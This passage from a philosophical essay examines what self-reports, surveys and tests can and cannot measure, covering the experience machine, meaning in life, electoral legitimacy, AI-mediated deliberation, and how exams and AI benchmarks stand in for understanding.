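In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objects that Boris would also be much happier in the machine. People could think contact with reality is good for him and still think the extra pleasure would be worth more. De Brigard's results fit this, because more people preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco. When Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

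The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Rowland should have let people answer that the two lives were equally good. The lack of that option matters less than it might seem, because people who saw no difference would have split about evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference which life Boris chose.

A more serious difficulty is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) suppose that a real life and a machine life both score 7 out of 10 for experience, but the real life scores 9 for contact with reality and the machine life scores 1. Imagine someone who is 95% sure that only experience counts, and gives a 5% chance to the view that reality counts just as much. They should value the real life at 7 + 0.05 × 9, or 7.45, and the machine life at 7 + 0.05 × 1, or 7.05. Even a near-certain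 hedonist should therefore choose the real life. If the machine life scored 7.5 for experience, it would be worth 7.55, and the same person should choose it instead.

Most of Rowland's subjects wrote that reality matters in itself, so their answers were more than a hedge. Together, the surveys suggest that most people give contact with reality some weight, but that many would give it up for enough happiness. Step 2 requires only that it has some value.

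It is less clear what people want to stay in contact with. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. People who value the real world should find the pill more acceptable because it leaves them there, but so should people who simply dislike tanks and electrodes. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42% of 140 Americans accepted a place in a machine, compared with 68% of another 101 who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Perhaps people mainly value contact with particular people, but hedonists would expect the same result, because a real life without family and friends would be less happy.

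### From what people value to what is valuable

Even a perfect survey shows only what people value. Weijers and Nicholls lay out the argument against hedonism as two inferences to the best explanation: people refuse the experience machine because reality matters to them, and reality matters to them because it really is good for them. Evidence of status quo bias weakens the first inference. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, weakens it in another way, arguing that respondents are calculating trade-offs between the two lives, not reporting what they think is valuable. Stevenson also objects that the surveys offered only two answers, so respondents could not say that the choice was hard.

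Bramble thinks these criticisms misunderstand Nozick's argument. Nozick uses the question of what you would choose only to get you thinking about which life is better, and a person could be irrationally afraid of the tank and still judge correctly that life in it would not be best. Nozick claims that we want reality because it is good, not that our wanting it makes it good.

Hedonists answer that we would have this conviction even if it were false. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive and so had more descendants. Matthew Silverstein suggests that wanting to keep track of reality usually makes people happier, which strengthens the desire until we see contact with reality as good in itself. Bramble asks which of our judgements about wellbeing would survive such explanations. Our ancestors presumably also gained from finding pleasure good, so a hedonist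 needs a further reason to trust that judgement but not the one about reality.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest instead that we may be confusing a morally better life with one that is better for the person living it, since a real life contributes something to the world and a life in a tank does not. This explanation works well for the experience machine but less well for undetected deception, because a woman whose husband deceives her may do just as much for others as one whose husband is faithful.

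*The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that expert philosophers are not immune to these biases. Some participants who rejected the machine for themselves would have advised a stranger to enter it.

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, concludes that the thought experiment gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively refute it. That seems right, and it makes step 2 likely but not certain. Some hedonists could also accept step 2. Fred Feldman has proposed a form of hedonism in which pleasure in something true adds more to a life than pleasure in something false. An official who accepted this theory would need to know which of a person's pleasures rested on mistakes, and could not find out by asking the person.

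Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, tested how ordinary people apply terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life". For every term, people's judgments depended far more on the state of mind of the person described than on that person's outside conditions. If ordinary usage is a good guide to what wellbeing is, self-reports usually capture most of it. They would be most misleading about people who are contented but badly deceived.

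### What somebody else could find out

LSE's *Knowing What's Good for You* questions the common belief that nobody knows better than you how well your life is going. In one example, Delphine thinks she has a loving marriage, but her husband does not care about her. He and her friends are undercover officers, because the police have mistaken her for someone else.

Facts of this kind are only hard to measure. The police have files, and a court could order their release. It is harder to find out whether a friend is sincere, since a skilled actor might behave exactly as a friend would, but the actor knows the truth and may tell somebody else. Much the same is true of online life. De Brigard mentions people who find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, a virtual world. The rooms there are simulated, but the people behind the other characters are real, and a user could arrange to meet them.

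The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that satisfaction with one's life amounts to wellbeing only if it is informed and the person's own. Researchers could make self-reports better informed by telling people the truth and asking again, but this can change what they are trying to measure. Telling Delphine the truth about her husband, for example, would change her marriage and perhaps end it before she could be asked about it again. A researcher could instead ask people in advance how much they would mind being deceived in various ways, and then find out who is being deceived. That would combine people's own judgments with facts they don't know, though people may be poor judges of situations they have only imagined.

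### Meaning in life

Philosophers disagree about whether a meaningful life must also involve something of value outside a person's mind. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. In *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and gave him a substance that made him long to roll stones. His work still achieves nothing, but he is now doing exactly what he wants. Taylor concluded that meaning comes from a person's own absorption in what they do, though he later put more weight on creative work.

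Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that meaning requires both subjective attraction and objective worth. A Sisyphus who enjoyed rolling his stone would meet only the first condition. Thaddeus Metz drops that condition in *Meaning in Life* (2013), though he allows that enjoying meaningful work may add to its meaning. He holds that people's lives gain meaning when they direct their reason towards the fundamental conditions of human life, as Nelson Mandela did in politics and Albert Einstein in physics. Metz suggests that even volunteering to be bored so that others will not be could make a life more meaningful.

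The *Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, which the psychologist Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006, has ten statements that people rate from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). Five concern the presence of meaning. Four of these are that you understand your life's meaning, have a clear sense of purpose, know what makes your life meaningful and have found a satisfying purpose. The fifth, which is scored in reverse, is that your life lacks a clear purpose. The other five statements are about searching for meaning. The questionnaire doesn't include other people's views of you or cover what your activities have achieved.

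The table shows how the three philosophers would judge two lives and how the people living them would probably score for the presence of meaning.

| | Contented Sisyphus | A bored surgeon who saves many lives |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (1970) | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Wolf | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Metz | Not meaningful | Meaningful |
| Questionnaire | High score | Low score |

The questionnaire's results match Taylor's view of both lives, Wolf's view of the surgeon's life only, and Metz's view of neither. Steger and colleagues designed it to measure the sense people make of their lives and the significance they feel, so these mismatches are not a design fault. It may measure both well, subject to the usual doubts about whether the steps on its scale are equal. But a high score does not prove that a life is meaningful in Wolf's or Metz's sense.

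Self-reports of meaning may still carry some information about how people value reality. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who agreed more strongly with the statement "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life" were somewhat more likely to refuse the machine. However, the link narrowly missed statistical significance, and Weijers had tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number.

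In experiments published in 2022, Michael Prinzing, Julian De Freitas and Barbara Fredrickson described people's lives and asked ordinary people how meaningful these lives were. Participants thought that a person's feelings and effect on the world each contributed separately to meaning. Feeling fulfilled made a life seem more meaningful even if the person spent it on something senseless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. But participants did not consider the lives of people engaged in immoral activities meaningful, however fulfilled those people felt.

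This is more generous than Wolf's view, which would deny meaning to the happy copyist, but it also conflicts with Taylor's. If participants use the word the same way when they talk about themselves, a questionnaire about felt meaning covers only part of what they mean by it. These experiments, like the surveys about Nozick's machine, show how people think about the good, not whether they are right.

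### Checking the facts and judging the worth

People's sense of meaning often rests on facts that somebody else could check. Suppose two historians each spend thirty years editing what they believe is a medieval chronicle. They are equally devoted and give identical answers to a questionnaire about how meaningful their work is, but one of the chronicles is a modern forgery. Neither historian can tell, though a laboratory could by dating the ink. If meaning depends on whether the work adds to our knowledge of the past, the ink test would reveal a difference in meaning that the questionnaire missed.

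The laboratory's tests cannot show how worthwhile it is to edit a genuine but minor chronicle, or whether a nurse spent the same thirty years on something more worthwhile. We could count the scholars who cite the edition and the patients who recovered, but we would still have to judge how much each matters. Wolf thinks some projects are objectively worth more than others, but offers no theory that would settle such cases.

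A panel could rank the projects instead. Its members would probably agree about extreme cases, since almost everyone would put developing a vaccine above copying the dictionary. Agreement would show that the rankings are reliable, but they could still be wrong if the whole panel shared a prejudice, for example against unpaid work at home. Regnault's thermometers also agreed with one another, but physicists could later check them against laws that connect temperature with other quantities. Nobody knows a law that connects the worth of a project with anything else we can observe. Unless we count people's considered judgements as evidence, we cannot measure that worth on any scale, even in principle.

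## Legitimacy and goods that depend on how an outcome came about

A questionnaire about a deceived wife's marriage misses a fact about the present, but other goods depend on facts about the past. Whether a watch is yours depends on whether you bought it or stole it, and you can't tell which by examining the watch. Political legitimacy, the rightfulness of a government or a decision, seems to be a good of this kind.

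### Being trusted and being rightful

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" only for what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) quotes his claim that all authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". People may believe in a government because it is old, because they have faith in its leader or because they trust its laws. Such belief gives a government descriptive legitimacy, while a government has normative legitimacy if it is rightful, whatever people think. A dictator with effective propaganda may have a great deal of descriptive legitimacy but no normative legitimacy.

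Surveys can measure descriptive legitimacy by asking people whether they accept the government's right to rule. The answers have the same problems of scale as answers about life satisfaction, and frightened people may lie. These problems make descriptive legitimacy hard to measure, but it is still measurable in principle.

In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) tried to join the two concepts. He held that a power is legitimate if it can be "justified in terms of" its subjects' beliefs, which is different from their believing that it is legitimate. *Book Review The Legitimation of Power* (2022) lists his three conditions: the power follows the rules, the society's beliefs and values justify those rules, and people show consent by their actions, for example by voting. Suppose people think that whoever gets the most votes should govern, and a president who lost has hidden the true count.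 They believe the president is legitimate, but they are wrong by their own standard.

To apply Beetham's test, we survey people to learn their standards, then check records to see whether the government meets them. The test still relies on local beliefs. If nearly everyone in a country, including most women, thinks that only men should vote, a government elected only by men could pass. Anyone who denies that this government has a right to rule needs a standard that a survey of that country would not supply.

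### Two elections with the same result

Suppose two towns each elect a mayor. In both, officials announce that the winner got 6,000 votes and the loser 4,000. The two mayors adopt the same policies, and 80% of people in each town say they trust the result. Officials in the first town counted the ballots, but those in the second burned the ballot boxes unopened and invented the totals.

A measure that uses only outcomes and attitudes must give both towns the same score, because the towns match on both. If the first mayor has a right to govern that the second lacks, that tie is wrong, so evidence about outcomes and attitudes cannot yield even an ordinal scale of normative legitimacy. The argument about lives that feel alike from within has the same form.

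Nozick drew a similar contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when discussing who should own what. Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution is just depends on its present pattern, such as how equal it is. Under a historical principle, it also depends on how people came to have what they have. If Ann has £10,000 and Ben has £5,000, the end-state verdict is the same whether Ann earned the money or stole it from Ben. Nozick pointed out that when we judge a prisoner's small share of good things, we ask what the prisoner did.

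If the people of the second town found out about the burned ballots years later, they would probably say they had been cheated all along, not just from the day they found out. That suggests they cared about the count itself and not only about being able to trust it. It does not prove they were right to, and a critic could still say that the town has lost nothing, since life there is just like life in the first.

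People can trust an outcome more even when no real vote produced it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 181 Americans vote on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage. Some participants also explored a display of other people's views, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. Every participant then saw a decision that went against them. The researchers had fixed this decision in advance and chosen which people to display so that their average support matched it. Participants who saw the display still reported more trust in the outcome than those who did not, by about 0.7 standard deviations. One suspected that the percentages were not real but was reassured by hearing their own recording, which was genuine, in the display. The study set out to measure perceived legitimacy, and its design shows how far this can differ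 from how the outcome was actually reached.

### What records can settle

An investigator who is allowed to look beyond outcomes and attitudes can easily tell the two towns apart, because the first town's ballots can be recounted and the second town's were burned. Whether officials followed a procedure is therefore only hard to measure, though it becomes much harder if they destroy the records or if the law requires them to be hidden. Secret ballots, for example, protect voters by making it impossible to trace a vote to the person who cast it.

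Kenya's 2017 presidential election shows how much records can settle. The electoral commission announced that Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54% to 44%, but a majority of the Supreme Court annulled the result (Mutuma, *Kenya's annulled presidential election*, 2021). The law required the commission to send the results from each polling station electronically and publish the forms online. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), Odinga's side complained that the commission had declared a winner before it had the forms from all 40,883 stations. The commission replied that it had relied on complete constituency totals. It admitted that some station forms did not match those totals, but blamed tired officials and said the errors did not change the result.

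Kenyatta's lawyer compared the electronic system to a *matatu*, a Kenyan minibus, arguing that its contents were what mattered. Lawyers on that side also argued that faults in sending the results could not void an election won by such a large margin. The court answered that "elections are not only about numbers", and that even in school mathematics a pupil must show how they reached the solution. Ndungu (2017), dissenting in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, thought the faults were neither deliberate nor in bad faith and should not override the voters' choice.

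Better records could have shown how many forms were late or wrong, but not how much a late form matters when the winner leads by ten points. Kenyan courts had already separated these questions. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Munya v Kithinji & 2 others* (2014) describes a dispute over a governor's election in which the Court of Appeal used a quantitative test for the figures and a qualitative test for the election process as a whole.

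The qualitative test may not yield even an ordinal scale of legitimacy. An election with all the faults of another plus one more is less legitimate, other things being equal. But suppose one election has late forms from a tenth of its polling stations, and another has perfect forms but kept one party off television. Neither has all the other's faults, so we can't tell which is worse by counting faults. The same problem arose for the scale of independence with Ida and Jon, who had each lost a different ability. A court can still declare each election valid or void without ranking them.

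### Which procedure confers authority

Even a complete record would not settle which procedures give anyone a right to rule. The table applies five accounts of legitimacy to the mayor whose officials burned the ballots, treating the mayor as the town's supreme ruler. The accounts follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, except for Beetham's three conditions.

| | What makes a power legitimate | The mayor with invented votes |
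|---|---|---|
| Weber | Its subjects believe in it | Legitimate |
| Beetham | It follows rules that shared beliefs justify, and people consent through their actions | Not legitimate |
| John Locke | Its subjects have consented, and it respects natural law | Probably not legitimate |
| Thomas Hobbes | Its subjects have agreed to obey, even under threat, and it protects them | Probably legitimate |
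| Joseph Raz | Obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do | Possibly legitimate |

Raz's account works best for experts and coordinators. A driver who follows police directions through a flooded city will probably get home more safely than one who guesses, and this gives the police authority over the driver's route. If both mayors give equally good directions, Raz's condition does not distinguish between them. The argument from the two towns therefore persuades only people who think that how a power came about matters in itself. Most of us think so about elections, but audits cannot show that we are right. To choose among the five accounts, we have to rely on moral argument and our considered judgements about cases like the two towns.

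### A perfect prediction of everyone's vote

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer called Multivac interviews a single citizen and then decides who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the story to ask why a sophisticated AI system should not replace voting. The case for replacing it is strongest when the system predicts every vote correctly. In a town of 10,000 voters, for example, it might declare a winner by 6,000 to 4,000, the same figures an election would have produced.

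The system's output is still not an election, because nobody has voted. Voting is an act, and on Beetham's account people show consent through such acts. A bank that knows you would accept a loan at 6% cannot charge you interest until you accept it. Similarly, a correct prediction that you would vote for a candidate does not mean that you have voted for them.

Greater accuracy would not make up for the missing votes. We could measure the system's accuracy by having 1,000 randomly chosen people vote and comparing their ballots with its predictions. If it got all 1,000 right, we could be 95% confident that it was wrong about fewer than 0.3% of voters, but the other 9,000 people would still not have voted.

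Revel and Pénigaud also argue that everyone can see how counting ballots treats people equally, but hardly anyone can see how a language model weighs what they have written. They add that citizens should share control equally and be able to contest a decision, and that a machine cannot answer for its choices as an official can. A better system might meet some of these objections by explaining its predictions and letting people correct them, but once everyone can correct the prediction of their own vote, and the correction counts, they are more or less voting.

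Another argument is that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. People's preferences depend partly on the campaign, the options and the arguments they hear. A system that predicts how people would vote today leaves out the effect of next month's debates, and to include them it would have to assume what the candidates would say. Replacing abstentions with predicted votes also removes any message people meant to send by abstaining. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports using more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate the choices of people who had not voted, but notes that abstaining can itself send a powerful message.

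A town can choose a mayor legitimately without an election. It could vote to let the machine choose, just as it could vote to draw lots, and that vote would give the mayor some authority. Revel and Pénigaud would still object to making the machine's output binding. They think people would soon defer to it blindly, because nobody would feel qualified to challenge a judgement that everyone considered superior. People who came of age after the vote would never have agreed to the arrangement.

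Existing systems are far from perfect prediction. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents join debates on behalf of absent users. When the agents wrote opinions from what they remembered about their users, the opinions were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues cite a definition on which an agent represents a person faithfully if it reaches the collective outcome that the person would have reached. This is an end-state definition, so it would count the perfect predictor as a faithful representative. Habermolt adds a historical element by letting users inspect, rewrite or withdraw what an agent has submitted in their name, but a user who never looks at a submission has not approved it.

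### Approval of statements written by AI

The best-known experiment on AI-mediated agreement gave predictions a smaller role. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain, in groups of about five, each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to select drafts. The members then ranked the selected drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

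Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time to one by a human mediator, who was another participant with some training rather than a professional. The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about 8 points on average after mediation, but did not change when people only read one another's opinions.

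Approval of the machine's statements measures how far participants endorse a text, but not why. As Tessler and colleagues point out, some may agree with the statement while others merely think it sums up the discussion fairly. Approval also doesn't show that the statement is well informed, since the system did not check facts. People outside the group have not agreed to anything, and some may have stayed away because of the machine. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

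Approval is also a risky target. Five people who disagree about privatising the National Health Service might all endorse the statement that it should serve patients well. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. Low and colleagues found some support for this worry when they compared ten ways of producing a group statement. No method was best at both reflecting the participants' views and giving policymakers something they could act on. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against deliberation.

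Researchers can also study the discussion itself. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 391 groups of three Americans to different preparations for an online discussion of a policy. In some groups, each member first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think. The language model that ran the chatbot also scored every relevant message in the discussions for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. The groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had watched an unrelated video. Unlike approval ratings, these scores are evidence about how people reached their views. But a good discussion does not give three strangers the authority to impose the policy they discussed, such as work requirements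 for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes.

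## Understanding and the tests that stand in for it

Understanding depends on what someone could do in situations that mostly never arise. Schools use exam results as a proxy for it, and AI developers use benchmarks, but a test can cover only a few of those situations.

### What understanding adds to correct answers

Suppose Omar and Priya both answer correctly that making a pendulum four times as long doubles the time it takes to swing. Omar has memorised the rule. Priya can also explain why a heavier weight makes no difference, predict that a pendulum clock would run slow on the Moon, and find the mistake in a friend's calculation. Most of us would say that Priya understands pendulums and Omar only knows a fact about them.

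The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that someone can know many separate facts about a subject without understanding it, because understanding requires grasping how the facts explain and depend on one another. The philosopher Catherine Elgin adds that what we grasp need not be strictly true. For example, the standard formula for a pendulum's period is accurate only for small swings, and a person who knows when it fails understands more than one who thinks it always holds.

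Someone who grasps these connections can explain them, apply them to new cases and correct mistakes. Nobody could list all the tasks this involves, because we can always invent another question about pendulums. A test with fixed questions therefore only samples the capacity we call understanding.

The questions on an exam represent the whole course as long as the choice of questions does not affect the teaching. Suppose a course covers 1,000 kinds of problem, and an exam contains 20 of them, picked at random. Each general principle takes a week to teach and lets pupils solve 50 more kinds. After ten weeks they can solve 500 kinds and will get about 10 of the 20 questions right, so the score is a fair estimate of how much of the course they have mastered.

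Now suppose the teacher has seen the exam and drills one question a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The pupils then get full marks but can solve only 20 kinds of problem. On a new exam with questions picked in the same way, they would average 0.4 marks out of 20. They have learned to answer the original questions, but their score no longer represents their knowledge of the course, because the teacher taught only what was in the sample.

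### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

Professors at the US Air Force Academy face a similar temptation, because they receive a copy of the exam before their students take it. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the academy's records of 10,534 students to find out whether professors who raise exam scores also prepare students well for later courses. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so good students can't seek out good professors. Every introductory calculus class follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam. The professors share the marking, each marking one question for every student, so lenient marking can't explain why one professor's students score higher.

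All students must then take courses that build on calculus, such as physics, mechanics and aeronautics, even if they plan to specialise in the humanities. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each calculus professor's effect on marks in calculus and, separately, on the same students' marks in later courses.

The two estimates ranked the professors in largely opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.68. The professor who ranked last for results in later courses ranked seventh for calculus results and sixth in students' evaluations. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus than students of newer professors, but better in later courses.

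The evidence that some professors harmed later results is weaker than the correlation of −0.68 makes it look. That figure was calculated from smoothed estimates for individual professors, and the statistical model behind those estimates gives a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. The differences by experience are better evidence, since they were statistically significant in both directions. All these effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raises a student's marks by only about 5% of a standard deviation.

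Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Experienced professors may teach more than the exam requires. But students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for it, in which case their later marks would partly measure effort.

Even so, the later courses measure understanding better than the calculus exam does. They test whether students can transfer what they learned to problems about aircraft and structures. By then, students have had time to forget memorised procedures, and the calculus professor has had less reason to prepare them for those particular questions. But officials who need to judge a professor this year cannot use results from a course that the students have not yet taken.

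Marks in the later courses could also become targets. If the academy paid calculus professors according to their students' marks in aeronautics, some might start drilling aeronautics questions. Carrell and West point to a pay scheme proposed by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal, which uses entirely new questions at each sitting so that teachers can't coach students on old ones.

### AI help and unaided exams

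AI tutors can also make scores a worse measure of understanding, by doing some of the student's work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either a chatbot much like ChatGPT or a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hinting version by 127%.

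All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had practised with the hinting version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so practice scores could more than double with no detectable gain in what students could do alone. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Bastani distinguishes between using AI as an assistant whose output you check and outsourcing your own work to it.

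*The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a larger study in China by Stromberg, Lei and Wu, found a similar pattern in 30 months of data on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but within six months their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The losses were mainly among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* notes that the students themselves reported when they first used AI. They also chose whether to use it, so some may have turned to AI because they were already falling behind.

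Two recent randomised university trials reached opposite results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large US university. They randomly chose which instructors' classes would get a tutor built on GPT-4o that drew on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, significant only at the 10% level.

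Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes also fell, by 0.90 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Liu and colleagues report that about 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Students may have understood less because they practised less. But final grades can include marks for assignments and discussions, so grades might have fallen even if students understood just as much.

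*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, supervised exams taken mostly on paper. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as simulations, role-play exercises and chatbots that question students before helping them. Some classes, chosen at random, introduced the tools at once, and the others waited at least a term. The tools raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Course evaluations did not detectably change, so a university that relied on them would have missed the improvement.

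Li and colleagues attribute their better result to instructors' freedom to design the tools. That may be right, but instructors in the other trial also chose the tutor's materials and could switch it between direct instruction and tutoring. The trials also differed in their subjects and measures of success.

Even supervised exams leave some doubt about whether students can transfer what they learned to unfamiliar problems. The instructors who designed the tools presumably knew what their exams usually covered, and nearly half of the students who said what they valued about the tools mentioned practice and exam preparation. Results from later courses would show how well students handle unfamiliar problems. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave students a delayed test after an experiment in mathematics practice. The most encouraging gains from AI tutoring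 were only marginally significant and came mainly on the material students had practised.

### Machines that pass human exams

Exams can test people's understanding because examiners know how people go wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In their framework, someone understands a concept if they correctly judge every possible example and definition of it. Nobody can test them all, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and write poems with the same mistake. A few well-chosen questions, called a keystone, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have.

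A keystone, a test that shows understanding in people, may not show it in a machine that makes different mistakes from ours. Suppose a language model correctly defines a haiku, then writes one with six syllables in the middle line instead of seven. It has passed the keystone without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

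"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also gave wrong answers to a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing.

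Students can recite definitions they do not understand, so a definition alone is a weak test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to several yes-or-no questions, but models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions. To show that the tasks were not simply too hard, the researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Scores from people on the same tasks would be stronger evidence.

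The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. Much more capable ones have since replaced them, so these failure rates do not describe current systems. The models available then already differed on a further test, in which a model produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether it was one. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. But when models had to grade their own answers to exam-style questions, including deliberately wrong answers, o3-mini gave the wrong verdict about a third of the time. Improvement on one test did not guarantee improvement on the other, so researchers need to check each new generation of models for mistakes that human exams would miss.

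In their review, Bean and colleagues found that many AI benchmarks also use contested definitions. Without an agreed definition of reasoning, for example, nobody can say which tasks a reasoning benchmark should represent.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* looked for this problem in the results. The study set aside eight of its 56 benchmarks, mostly because they barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, reasoning tests should agree with one another more than they agree with knowledge tests, but often they did not. The labels may be wrong, or one general ability may drive both sets of scores, which the analysis did not rule out.

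Safety tests with the same label often gave conflicting results, although this may be because a label such as "bias" covers several different things. In a question from one bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy on this benchmark tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Benchmarks that used a language model to mark written answers tended to rank models similarly, and this shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

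Developers can also drill models for a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble the questions in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. A model trained this way could score well for the same reason as the pupils who learned 20 kinds of problem out of 1,000.

### Whether varied performance is enough

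Someone could accept all this and conclude only that the tests were too narrow. If a person or a machine could explain pendulums, predict their behavior on the Moon, correct other people's mistakes and do equally well on any new question, it is hard to say what understanding they would lack. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held a similar view in 1949, treating understanding as part of knowing how to do things. The framework of Mancoridis and colleagues also fits this view, because a model that judged every example correctly would count as understanding the concept.

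Some evidence suggests that a wide enough sample of tests works. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, combined results from many benchmark tasks to estimate a few underlying capabilities, accounting for each model's size. These estimates predicted scores on tasks left out of the calculation better than an existing method did. A flawed benchmark matters less if many others, with different flaws, support the same conclusion.

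The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that good performance can come from the wrong kind of process. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies to anything a person might say. It would pass any test of conversation up to a given length, but Block thought it would have no intelligence. If he is right, performance is evidence of understanding but not the same thing.

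Block's example shows that a machine could in principle pass a test of understanding without understanding, but nobody could build the machine he describes. If a conversation had only 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each, the machine would have to store 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real system has to answer most new questions by using what it has learned about others. It may still rely on shortcuts, but these are more likely to fail as the questions become more varied and less predictable. Researchers can also study how a machine produces its answers, and Block's objection does not apply to that evidence.

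Understanding can be measured in principle, as long as we specify which tasks matter and can keep setting fresh ones. The share of those tasks that someone can do is on a ratio scale, and we can estimate it by sampling. With 100 fresh questions chosen at random, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 3. Measuring understanding is hard in practice because writing new questions costs money and waiting for results from later courses takes time.

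To give a single score for how well someone understands physics as a whole, we have to decide how much each topic counts, as well as ask questions the student hasn't seen before. If Priya understands pendulums better than Omar does, and Omar understands magnets better, neither ranks above the other overall until we choose those weights. A school can choose them to suit its purpose, such as counting magnets more for future electrical engineers, but another school could reasonably choose different weights and reverse the ranking.

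## Rewarding truthful answers when no one can check them

A test of understanding needs an examiner who knows the right answers. For many questions we would like to ask an expert or an AI system, there is no such examiner, so any reward for a good answer has to depend on something other than whether it is right.

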